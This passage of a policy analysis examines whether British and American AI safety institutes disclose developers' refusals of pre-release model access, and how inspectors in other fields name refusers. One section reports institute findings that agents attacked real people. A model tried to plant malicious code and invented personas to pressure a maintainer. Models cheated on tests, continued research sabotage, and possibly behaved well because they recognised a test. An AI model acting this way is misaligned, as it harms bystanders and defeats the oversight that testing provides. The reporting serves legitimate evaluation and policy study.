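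Diplomacy can explain only part of the ministers' silence. They were already declining to discuss AISI's access in April 2024 and January 2026, before there is any sign that Washington had asked developers to exclude AISI. The wish to avoid offending an ally is also a better excuse for omitting the White House's role than for omitting the missed test. Ministers could have said that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 without criticising anyone, by confirming the missed test, as de Zoete did, and declining to discuss the reason.

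### Two readings of the episode

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". According to The Next Web, he said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a review by CAISI alone would be a poor substitute, and Americans would also lose out because they use the same models. In 2025, both institutes found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products that the companies then fixed.

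Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thought the episode was "just the start of what is to come". He believed that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

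Both men wrote before Politico reported the White House request, which supports McBride's account of American motives. The October reversal and the tests of Mythos 5.2 suggest that AISI's access was not already ending, but they don't refute a prediction about the next two years. Narayan's caution about permanence suggests that the minister saw the danger.

McBride's prediction, if correct, also weakens the case for staying silent. Ministers who keep refusals private to protect AISI's access are withholding information from the public now in return for tests later. If the White House is likely to end that access within two years whatever Britain says, there are fewer later tests to protect. Ministers could still hope that staying on good terms with Washington would delay the end of access.

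### CAISI's different problem

CAISI doesn't face the same difficulty as AISI, because the US government has far more power over American developers. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, signed the June directive against Anthropic. If a developer refused to let CAISI test a model, the department could put pressure on it, even though no law entitles CAISI to a copy outright. Companies also want government contracts and a place among the White House's trusted partners, and RUSI argues that early-access arrangements can give them an advantage in getting both.

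This makes the fear of losing access a weaker explanation for CAISI's silence than for AISI's. A developer could hardly punish CAISI for naming it without also antagonizing the administration. But CAISI's officials aren't free to decide what to disclose, because they answer to an administration that chose to keep its framework for reviewing models secret and may have its own reasons for saying little about refusals. Announcing that an American company had denied CAISI access would suggest that the voluntary system had failed, and it would strengthen the case of members of Congress who want compulsory tests.

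Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that details of CAISI's May agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. They gave no reason for the removal, which may have been due to a change of policy or a redesign of the site.

The September request also put CAISI in an awkward position as AISI's partner. The two had tested the same companies' safeguards in 2025, and American testers might reasonably have wanted AISI's help with Mythos 5.1. But the request came from the White House, so any CAISI staff who disagreed with it would have had to object to a decision by their own government. British ministers could at least lobby Washington, and an MP or a journalist could ask them what they had done.

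## Whether the institutes can check testing pledges

An institute can be very good at testing models and still lack most of what it needs to show that a developer broke a testing pledge. To learn whether a model can break into a computer network, AISI or CAISI needs the model itself, skilled staff and enough time. It may not need the model to show a broken pledge, since the lack of access could be the main evidence. But it does need a pledge clear enough that a breach can be identified, knowledge of what access the developer gave, freedom to report a breach, and some protection if the developer retaliates.

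### What each institute has

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has little text to hold developers to. The Bletchley statement never mentions access, and in 2024 AISI said only that the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". Accounts also differ on which companies made commitments. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May 2024 that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to giving AISI their latest models before release, while Sunak had named only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta is on neither list, so an official who wanted to accuse it over the untested model Politico reported in April 2024 would have had only the Bletchley statement to quote.

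CAISI is better placed to check these pledges because its agreements are more specific and its lawyers can read the full terms. The public can't see those terms, so outsiders would have to trust CAISI's judgment about any breach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more exact than any of these pledges. Companies that sign it must have qualified outsiders assess their models, and must give those outsiders adequate access, technical information, time and computing resources. Adequate access can include the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies are exempt in some cases, for instance if they make reasonable efforts and still can't find an evaluator. But a company can meet the code by hiring a private firm, so the code doesn't entitle AISI or CAISI to access any model.

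Both institutes know whether a model arrived. AISI probably often knows that one is coming too, since it says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". It is harder for an institute to know whether it received the right model. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which an institute tests one version and the developer releases another that behaves differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 and also the final candidates for launch, while Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Supplying an early snapshot is legitimate, since it gives testers a head start and the developer time to fix problems. But testers who see only the snapshot must take the developer's word that their results apply to the released model, or repeat the tests after launch.

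The same comparison has some of the best public evidence on what outside testers may publish. OpenAI put testers under a nondisclosure agreement before GPT-5's release, and they needed the company's approval to publish anything from that period. After the release, they could publish tests they ran independently on the public model. OpenAI also had the final say over which parts of their work went into its system card. Anthropic and xAI let testers publish after a company review, which may include redactions.

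Those were the companies' terms for outside testers in general. AISI and CAISI may have negotiated better ones in their unpublished access agreements. The terms also cover test results, and an institute that never received a model has none to send for review. A promise to keep the negotiations confidential could still stop it from mentioning the refusal.

Neither institute has legal protection against a developer that responds to criticism by withholding its next model. In Britain, the AI law that the government once planned might have helped. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the press reported that DSIT wanted to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to move AISI to arm's length from government. The move would have given AISI greater independence from ministers who wanted to avoid a row, but it would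 not have stopped a developer from retaliating. The value of binding commitments would have depended on their wording, because a developer legally required to consider outside tests "as appropriate" still has wide discretion. CAISI is less vulnerable to developers than AISI is, but probably more vulnerable to pressure from its own superiors.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

If the institutes won't name the developers that refuse access, outsiders could try to identify them by listing every model an institute has reported testing and suspecting the developers of the rest. How well this works depends on how many of its completed tests the institute reports.

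Suppose developers release 100 new models and an institute asks to test all of them before launch. Developers refuse access to 20, so the institute tests 80 and publishes something about 32 of them (40%). That leaves 68 models with no public report, and developers refused access to 20 of these, or 29%. A journalist who accused developers of refusing access to all 68 would be wrong about 71% of them.

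If the institute reported on 90% of the models it tested, only 8 tested models would lack a report. The public would see 28 models with no report, and the chance that any one of them was a refusal would rise to 20/28, or 71%. In general, if developers refuse a fraction f of requests and the institute reports on a fraction r of its tests, the chance that a model with no report was a refusal is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − r)).

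| Share of completed tests that the institute reports | Developers refuse 5% | Developers refuse 20% | Developers refuse 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 8% | 29% | 63% |
| 70% | 15% | 45% | 77% |
| 90% | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When an institute reports only some of its completed tests, refusals can stay hidden even if nobody there is trying to protect a developer, because a missing report doesn't show whether the developer denied access. Cooperative developers can also be falsely accused of refusing, since the institute may have tested most of the models without a report.

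The calculation assumes that the institute asks for every model, but AISI has limited staff and must choose. Suppose it asks for only 70 of the 100 models. Developers refuse 14 of those requests, and the institute tests the other 56 models and reports on 90% of them, or about 50. That leaves about 50 models with no public report: 30 that the institute never asked for, 14 that developers refused and about 6 that it tested but didn't report on. The chance that any one of them was a refusal falls to 28%, about the same as with 40% reporting in the first example. Outsiders would therefore need to know which models the institute requested as well as which it tested.

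Nobody outside government knows how much of its testing AISI reports publicly. In August 2026 AISI published results from a cyber test of seven models, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that AISI did not name five of them. It named only the two that misbehaved. The other five accounted for 44 of the 122 runs and, by AISI's count, took no unsanctioned actions. One exercise can't establish a general rate, and AISI may have discussed some of the five elsewhere. Still, anyone who used the published results to work out which developers cooperate with AISI would have missed up to five tested models.

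Some developers' own documents help show whether an institute tested a model. OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5, including both institutes, according to the Future of Life Institute. If a later OpenAI system card left out AISI, readers would have some reason to suspect that AISI had not tested the model. Google did not name its outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so AISI's absence from its report meant very little. For Meta's Llama 4, the entry on outside testing reads "Not Mentioned". Meta may have refused a test, never been asked for one, or not reported one. This method is therefore least useful for the developers that disclose the least, which are the ones outsiders have most reason to wonder about.

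### What AISI published about AI agents in 2026

AISI has been much more open about how models behave. Its results on AI agents in the second half of 2026 were bad for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It asked each agent to find a protected piece of data. It left the open internet available and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic.

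According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed because human reviewers spotted it.

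UK AISI also published its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt had misled the agent into treating the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had been too slow to reconsider its internet access policy as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It said it intended to have METR do an independent review.

The August report is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. AISI would have struggled to keep the incident private because it had to tell GitHub, which hosted the project, and other people the agents had targeted. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed their own security incidents on 21 and 30 July, according to iTnews, which made it easier for AISI to go public. However, AISI could have described the incident without naming the models, but it published a count for each of the two.

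AISI's follow-up in October is better evidence, because AISI could have stopped at the incident report. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. During long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The AISI researchers took a summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using simulated internet replies so that it could not reach anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt anybody.

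After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Mythos 5 was the worst of the seven models compared, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but six of the seven frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. In a second experiment, the researchers ran eight recent models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and again found unauthorized attacks by models other than Mythos 5.

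AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day, 23 October, and disagreed about why newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thought better training might have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues thought test recognition might partly explain the good results of Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. AISI did not endorse the explanation that was better for Anthropic's reputation, as an institute anxious to please the company could easily have done.

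In another analysis of cyber tests, published in July, the AI Security Institute found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. The institute also gave models work in which sabotage of AI research was already under way. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% and 4% for two earlier Anthropic models, while Opus 4.7 never did.

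### Why frank results don't lead to frankness about access

AISI depended on the developers even when it was criticising them. Järviniemi and colleagues could run the models with the cyber filters off and read their full written reasoning. They also agreed terms with Anthropic that let a few researchers at each organisation study the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI could report in such detail because Anthropic kept cooperating, and it could not publish anything comparable about a developer that supplied nothing.

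Other people can also check a test result. Anthropic did its own analysis of the July incident, and AISI arranged to share the transcripts with METR. If AISI accused a developer of refusing access, the evidence would be private emails and phone calls between the two, and they might disagree about what AISI had asked for. A cautious official could therefore approve the October report but object to a single sentence about a refusal.

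An institute that publishes frank test results but doesn't disclose refusals also treats cooperative developers unfairly. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous agents. One lets AISI test its agent with the filters off, and AISI publishes an account of how the agent attacked strangers. The other refuses, and AISI publishes nothing. A customer would probably conclude that the second developer's agent was safer. Anthropic got most of the bad headlines in August partly because it had given AISI a version of Mythos 5 that AISI could test thoroughly. The harsher AISI's reports are, the more a developer gains by refusing, unless the public also learns about the refusal.

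The October results include Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested before launch. They show how the model behaved in AISI's simulations, but not when AISI received it.

### The dispute over teeth

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote in response to the Mythos 5.1 story that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth". According to The Next Web, he wanted governments to make independent safety testing compulsory.

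The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a fuller version of this argument in May 2024. It believed that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested. It wanted AISI to have the power to demand models and their training data, and to block releases that looked too dangerous. It thought testing meant little without a power of approval, and compared the voluntary system to one in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own new drugs and the regulator could not withhold approval.

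AISI's lack of statutory powers is a strong reason not to rely on it to keep dangerous models off the market. It explains less well why AISI doesn't report broken pledges, because reporting a missed test takes no legal power. The Financial Times has no right to demand models, but it reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. With statutory powers, AISI would have less to fear from speaking publicly, but it could use those powers and still keep the results of its requests private.

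Defenders of the present arrangement can correctly say that AISI never claimed to be a regulator, as its founding paper shows, and it would be unfair to blame AISI for failing to stop a launch. But in the same paper, the UK government said it had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations", independent of commercial pressures. The public can't hold anyone to account for a missing evaluation if it doesn't know that the institute wanted one. AISI's limited role doesn't excuse the silence about refusals, because a body can report facts without regulating anybody, as AISI did in August.

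Another reply is that private pressure secures more testing than public criticism would, and that testing does more for safety than an announcement. AISI's work before release has been useful. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. OpenAI's account of what was probably the same work doesn't say when the weaknesses were fixed, so outsiders can't confirm that all the fixes came before release.

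These successes show what AISI can do once a developer gives it access, but not that keeping quiet about refusals secured that access. Testing that would require a record of which developers first refused, what officials did next, and how often the developers then changed their minds. Only the institutes, their governments and the developers could compile it. The one reversal the public knows about, when the White House relented in October 2026, followed both private lobbying and extensive press coverage, so each side can cite it as evidence. Private pressure may well work better, but those who argue this are asking the public to accept it on evidence that only they and the developers hold.

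Defenders can also point out that ministers still learn of refusals, so somebody with political power can act on them. AISI can communicate directly with the top of government. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published their letter the next day. They told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If AISI can tell him that, it can presumably also tell him that a company has withheld a model. Narayan's lobbying over access that autumn shows that ministers do sometimes act.

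Reporting refusals to ministers is a safeguard against a developer that hopes nobody in government will notice. It is a poor check on the pledges themselves, because ministers negotiated and announced them, so a refusal makes ministers look naive as well as the developer unreliable. Ministers also want the same companies to invest in Britain. An outsider can't verify that AISI told a minister about a particular refusal, or that the minister acted on it. MPs could normally find out by asking, but Narayan declined to answer when one asked in January 2026.

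The American version of this reply is even harder to test. CAISI can report a refusal to the commerce secretary, who has more ways to put pressure on an American company than any British minister does. But CAISI publishes too little for outsiders to check whether that happens. If a developer turned CAISI down, the public could not tell whether the secretary had changed the developer's mind with a phone call, as defenders of voluntary testing hope, or had let the matter drop.

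## Ways to make refusals public

Inspectors in other fields routinely name those who refuse them access. The American bodies that oversee auditors and imported goods do this with strong legal powers, while the United Nations' human rights experts do it with almost none.

### Auditors in China and Hong Kong

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress set up, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies on American stock markets, including firms abroad. The Chinese authorities had always obstructed its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. In December 2021 the board announced a formal finding that it could not fully inspect or investigate firms in either place (PCAOB 2021). In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of those firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion.

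Appendices to the finding named the firms, but the PCAOB blamed the Chinese authorities. The authorities had insisted on a cooperative agreement before giving access, then took positions that kept the two sides from completing one or carrying it out in full.

Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, three such findings in consecutive years would have barred the companies these firms audited from trading on American markets. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on access, and the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to test it. According to PCAOB (2022), the staff chose which audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, and deliberately included kinds that China had previously refused to show them, such as audits of large state-owned enterprises. They saw complete working papers and interviewed everyone they asked to.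 That December the PCAOB withdrew its finding.

The PCAOB credits the threatened trading ban for its access to Chinese firms. It has an interest in praising a law that gave it more leverage, but the timing supports its claim, since access came within a year of the first finding. The PCAOB also used a milder form of naming by listing on its website 20 firms in jurisdictions that had denied it access. According to National Law Review, this list did not count as a formal finding under the Act. Publishing it required no trading ban, but there is no sign that the list alone got inspectors into a Chinese firm.

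The finding is a useful precedent for a case like Mythos 5.1, in which a developer may have withheld a model because its government asked. The PCAOB identified the firms it could not inspect but made clear that a government was responsible. It did this even though American law prohibited it from giving details of particular investigations, so an inspector can keep its inquiries confidential and still say publicly that it has no access.

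### Foreign factories that refuse American inspectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can get a warrant to inspect an American food factory that refuses entry. It can't do that abroad, but it can stop a foreign factory's products at the border, using public "Red Lists" of factories that have refused inspection.

The FDA's *Refusal of Inspection by a Foreign Food Establishment or Foreign Government* (2022) defines refusal broadly, to include "statements, actions, and passive behaviors" that prevent or delay an inspection. A food company refuses if it ignores a written request for 24 hours, postpones the inspection without a reasonable explanation, limits inspectors to an unreasonably short visit, or removes relevant information from records before handing them over. A developer that gave AISI four days with the public version of a chatbot might well count as refusing under a similar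 definition.

The FDA notifies a company when it adds the company to the list. The company can contest the decision in writing at any time. It can also ask for an inspection to get off the list, but it may then wait a year or more for inspectors to return. If a foreign government blocks the inspection, the FDA warns that government of the consequences before listing the plant.

Some companies stay on the lists for years. FDA's *Import Alert 89-16* (2025), which covers makers of medical devices, names six companies in China, India, South Korea and Taiwan. The oldest entry dates from May 2013. Some of these companies may have stopped selling to Americans, but an import ban evidently doesn't always persuade a company to admit inspectors. The FDA still maintains such lists, and it updated the one for drug plants in September 2026, according to FDA's *Import Alert for Industry Type A Medicated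 Articles*.

Border staff need these lists to know whose goods to hold, whereas an AI institute would publish a refusal only to inform people.

### Human rights experts without powers

The UN Human Rights Council appoints independent experts to investigate subjects such as torture or the situation in a particular country. These experts can visit a country only if its government agrees, but the UN still runs a public database of the visits they have requested and how governments responded.

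The UN Human Rights Council's annual reports name governments that deny access to its experts. *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025) lists eight states that were still refusing the experts assigned to them, including Belarus, Iran, Israel and Myanmar. It also counts 24 countries that had accepted no visit in five years despite five or more pending requests, and describes partial refusals, in which a government admits only the experts it prefers or keeps experts out of certain regions.

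Because the database is public, outsiders can analyze it. *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts*, by ISHR, a group that campaigns for human rights defenders, found that China had 21 unconfirmed requests in March 2026, more than any other state. Nine of the 13 states with at least ten pending or declined requests were Council members. Nobody outside government could produce a similar ranking of AI developers.

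A count of unanswered requests can mislead. In the same data, Brazil and Colombia both have many pending requests, but over five years Brazil hosted five visits and Colombia nine. The UN's shortage of money has also cut the number of visits each expert can make from two a year to one, so an expert might not be able to visit promptly even after a government agreed. An AI institute would likewise need to publish its completed tests alongside its refused requests, and admit when it had been too busy to test a model.

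Publicity has not persuaded the most reluctant governments, such as Pakistan, which has hosted no expert visit since 2012. In 2024, seven countries admitted an expert after receiving none in the previous five years, but the UN did not link this to the published lists in its report.

### Whether naming requires legal power

All three bodies published names without the power to compel access. Legal power mattered afterward, because the PCAOB and the FDA could threaten a company's access to the American market, while the UN's experts could only repeat their requests.

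The UN is the closest match for AISI, because its experts also depend on the consent of those they want to inspect. Some governments have retaliated by boycotting particular experts or attacking them personally, yet the experts still made 57 visits to 44 states in 2024. This suggests that inspectors who depend on consent can publish refusals and continue to work, but it doesn't show that AISI could do so without consequences. The UN can lose the cooperation of a few of its 193 member states, whereas if AISI lost OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, it would have very little left to test before release.

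The UN also has the advantage of recording every request in the same way. A government may dislike its entry in the database, but no official singled it out. AISI's staff would currently have to decide to embarrass a particular company each time they publicly reported a refusal.

### What European bodies said about Mythos

European officials complained openly about access to an AI model in 2026. AISI got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model that April, but the European Union's bodies did not.

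European authorities said little at first. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies, and according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Claudia Plattner, who heads the German agency, said the talks had given it some insight into the model but no chance to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. No one answered the question of whether the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces EU law on general-purpose AI models, had received access.

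Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, then said that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). A week later Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, called for Europe to officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", for access, according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026).

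The Commission became more direct in May, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a press briefing that it had tried for weeks to get access to Mythos without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed to a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. LaCasse adds in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Regnier promised the Commission would get access if it needed it once its enforcement powers began in August. British ministers have never spoken this plainly to Parliament about a named model.

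Anthropic offered ENISA access at the end of May, about three weeks after Sioli spoke. ENISA remained fairly open during the negotiations. One official confirmed that it did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A spokesperson said that the two sides were still negotiating the conditions, which heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports included how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the American export order of June then cut ENISA off, while companies such as Cisco kept an earlier preview version.

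On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA was now testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also reported that neither ENISA nor AISI had Mythos 5.1. It could cite the Commission's spokesperson for ENISA, but had to rely on an unnamed insider for AISI.

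Public complaint did not stop Anthropic from making its offer, and may have encouraged it. In May George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission offering a model with hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid a public refusal, since it can help a competitor.

The Europeans had an easier choice than AISI. It was already public that Mythos existed and that Anthropic was restricting it, so they revealed no secret. They weren't accusing Anthropic of breaking a promise to them, and they had almost no access to lose. The Commission's frankness is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an institute with regular access named a partner that had denied it a model.

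### Options for AI

Parliament or Congress could require developers to give an institute each major model a fixed time before release, perhaps 30 days. This would do the most to prevent missed tests, but it would not by itself end the secrecy, because if a model arrived three weeks late, the developer and the institute could still settle the matter privately. The law would therefore also have to require the institute to publish breaches, and it would need something like the FDA's definition of refusal to cover token access. A British requirement could also conflict with an American order. In June 2026, Anthropic could not have supplied Mythos 5 to a foreign institute without defying its own government, whatever British law required. A developer in that position would probably delay its British launch.

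A lighter law could require developers to state in each system card who tested the model and when. For AISI and CAISI, developers would also state whether the institute asked for the model, when it received it, and whether it got a version with reduced safeguards. They would have to give negative answers too, because otherwise a company could list the testers it admitted and leave out the one it turned away.

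The main advantage is that the developer would make the disclosure, so the institute would not have to accuse anyone. AISI would need to speak only if the card was wrong. But the rule would fail if the card came late or not at all, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers might also claim that a release to selected customers did not count, which would have exempted Mythos 5.1. And a company that had discouraged a formal request over the phone could truthfully write that AISI never made one.

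AISI could instead publish a standard notice within, say, a week of every major release. In it, AISI would give the date it received the model, or state that it did not have the model before release, and would say whether it had asked for it. In September 2026, one notice would have shown that AISI received GPT-6 Astra before launch, and another that it did not receive Mythos 5.1. AISI would not need to explain why in either case. It could show the developer the notice beforehand and print its reply, as the FDA lets companies contest a listing.

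Because every release would get the same notice, AISI would not have to choose when to embarrass a developer, and outsiders would no longer mistake an unreported test for a refusal. AISI might be able to start without new legislation, depending on what its unpublished access agreements allow. It would need to publish a rule for what counts as a major release, or officials could leave out awkward cases. It might also avoid asking for models it expected not to get, to keep its record looking good, though outsiders could at least see the number of entries marked "not requested" grow. The greatest danger is that developers would refuse to sign access agreements on these terms.

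Institutes worried about upsetting a negotiation could disclose refusals after a delay. The UN waits 60 days before publishing its experts' letters to governments about alleged abuses. The PCAOB gives auditors a year to correct weaknesses in their quality control and publishes the ones they fail to fix. In AI, a long delay would make the information much less useful. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor in November. A 60-day rule would have revealed the missed test on 31 October, just before the new model came out, while a six-month rule would have kept it private until March 2027. By then the disclosure could still help MPs judge whether developers keep their promises, but it would be too late for most customers choosing a model.

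AISI could also report refusals in confidence to a parliamentary committee, perhaps every three months. MPs would see which models it had requested, what it received and how ministers responded. They could then check claims such as Narayan's that AISI's access is unparalleled, and publish totals without naming companies. CAISI could report to the committees of Congress that oversee the Commerce Department.

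This would protect commercial secrets better than the other options, but the public would have to trust the committee. Its members could not easily criticise a developer without revealing what they had learned, and a leak could damage the arrangement. The reporting would also have to be a standing obligation, because when a Commons committee asked for the names of developers that had refused access, the government did not supply any.

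The system card rule and the standard notice would work best together, because the public could compare two accounts of the same event from parties with different interests and see any disagreement. The committee could handle the reasons for a refusal, which are more likely to be sensitive.

### What existing laws and bills would reveal

The European Union has gone furthest towards making access compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, commission independent evaluations of a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said requests for access would become mandatory where necessary, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

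These powers may not apply to a model before it enters the European market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been left out over Mythos because Anthropic had not released it there. However, EU guidelines treat some internal use as equivalent to a release, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service in the EU.

The Commission also had these powers for more than a month before ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was announced, but apparently didn't use them to get it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes a voluntary arrangement that took five months, and notes that the Commission has not said whether public pressure helped. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objected in June that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private company. The think tank wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate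 hacking capabilities itself.

If a developer defied a formal demand from the AI Office, the public would probably learn of it when the Commission imposed a fine. A request that the Commission quietly dropped might never become public. The Act does not entitle AISI or CAISI to model access, or require them to report when they do not get it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the system card rule. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none would have to disclose that, but one that had denied access to AISI or CAISI could comply by describing the work of a private testing firm. Developers may also withhold details to protect trade secrets or national security.

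Other American measures, including New York's law (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and Illinois's (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), concentrate on safety plans, incidents and audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes the three main proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

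| Measure | Main provisions on safety or testing | Would it reveal a refusal to a government tester? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Probably not, because withholding a model from a tester is not a safety incident |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 | Perhaps, if a developer's own framework promised the access and the auditor's finding became public |
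| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator published it or blocked the model |
| MONITOR Act (US Senate bill) | Federal approval before an advanced model's release | Often, if the regulator published its approvals, because an unapproved release would stand out |
| SAFE AI Act (US discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | To officials, almost certainly; to the public, only if they reported it |
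| The British government's promised AI law | No bill published | Not on its own, because a statutory AISI could still keep refusals private |

None of the American proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. Even the MONITOR Act would cover only refusals to an American regulator, so a developer could get approval in Washington and still deny AISI access to the model.

### The case against compulsion and naming

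Compulsory testing would slow some releases. If five governments each required 30 days with a model and tested it one after another, the developer would wait 150 days. They could test it at the same time, but then a dangerous unreleased model would be available in five places. Delay can also reduce safety. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, so a hospital or bank might stay vulnerable for longer while governments completed their tests.

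The ENISA negotiations support the worry about leaks. After Anthropic's offer, the European side still needed to arrange secure access to the model, according to a source in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Techzine reports that the EU's planned secure platform for testing such models would not be ready until the end of 2026. If European law had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos in April, the model might have gone to an agency that could not store it securely. A sensible law would make access depend on the institute's security, though developers could then use security as an excuse for delay.

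Developers might also avoid a country with strict rules. The FDA's threat works because foreign companies want American customers, and the PCAOB's worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Britain has a smaller market, so if it alone required testing, a developer could launch elsewhere first and British businesses would have to wait. The business secretary's warning about losing access to foreign technology is therefore plausible, at least for a demanding law. It is less convincing if the EU or the United States imposed the same duty, since few developers could do without those customers.

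Naming developers that refuse access has different drawbacks. A developer that wanted to avoid a bad entry might offer AISI a few days with the public chatbot, which would use up staff time and produce a reassuring notice. Notices should therefore include dates and the version supplied. A published refusal might also mislead customers about risk, because a company with a good reason to withhold a fairly harmless model could get a worse entry than one that supplied a dangerous model.

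Most arguments against compulsory testing apply only weakly to a notice published after launch. Such a notice doesn't delay a release or give any government another copy of a model. It also seems very unlikely that a developer would leave the British market to avoid one line on a government website.

A developer could stop cooperating with AISI, and nobody has good evidence on how likely that is. The government could find out by having AISI publish standard notices for a year, after warning every developer in advance. If several then withdrew access or refused to renew their agreements, the officials who prefer silence would have the evidence they now lack, and AISI could end the trial. AISI might lose some tests in the meantime, and some developers might not come back when the notices stopped.
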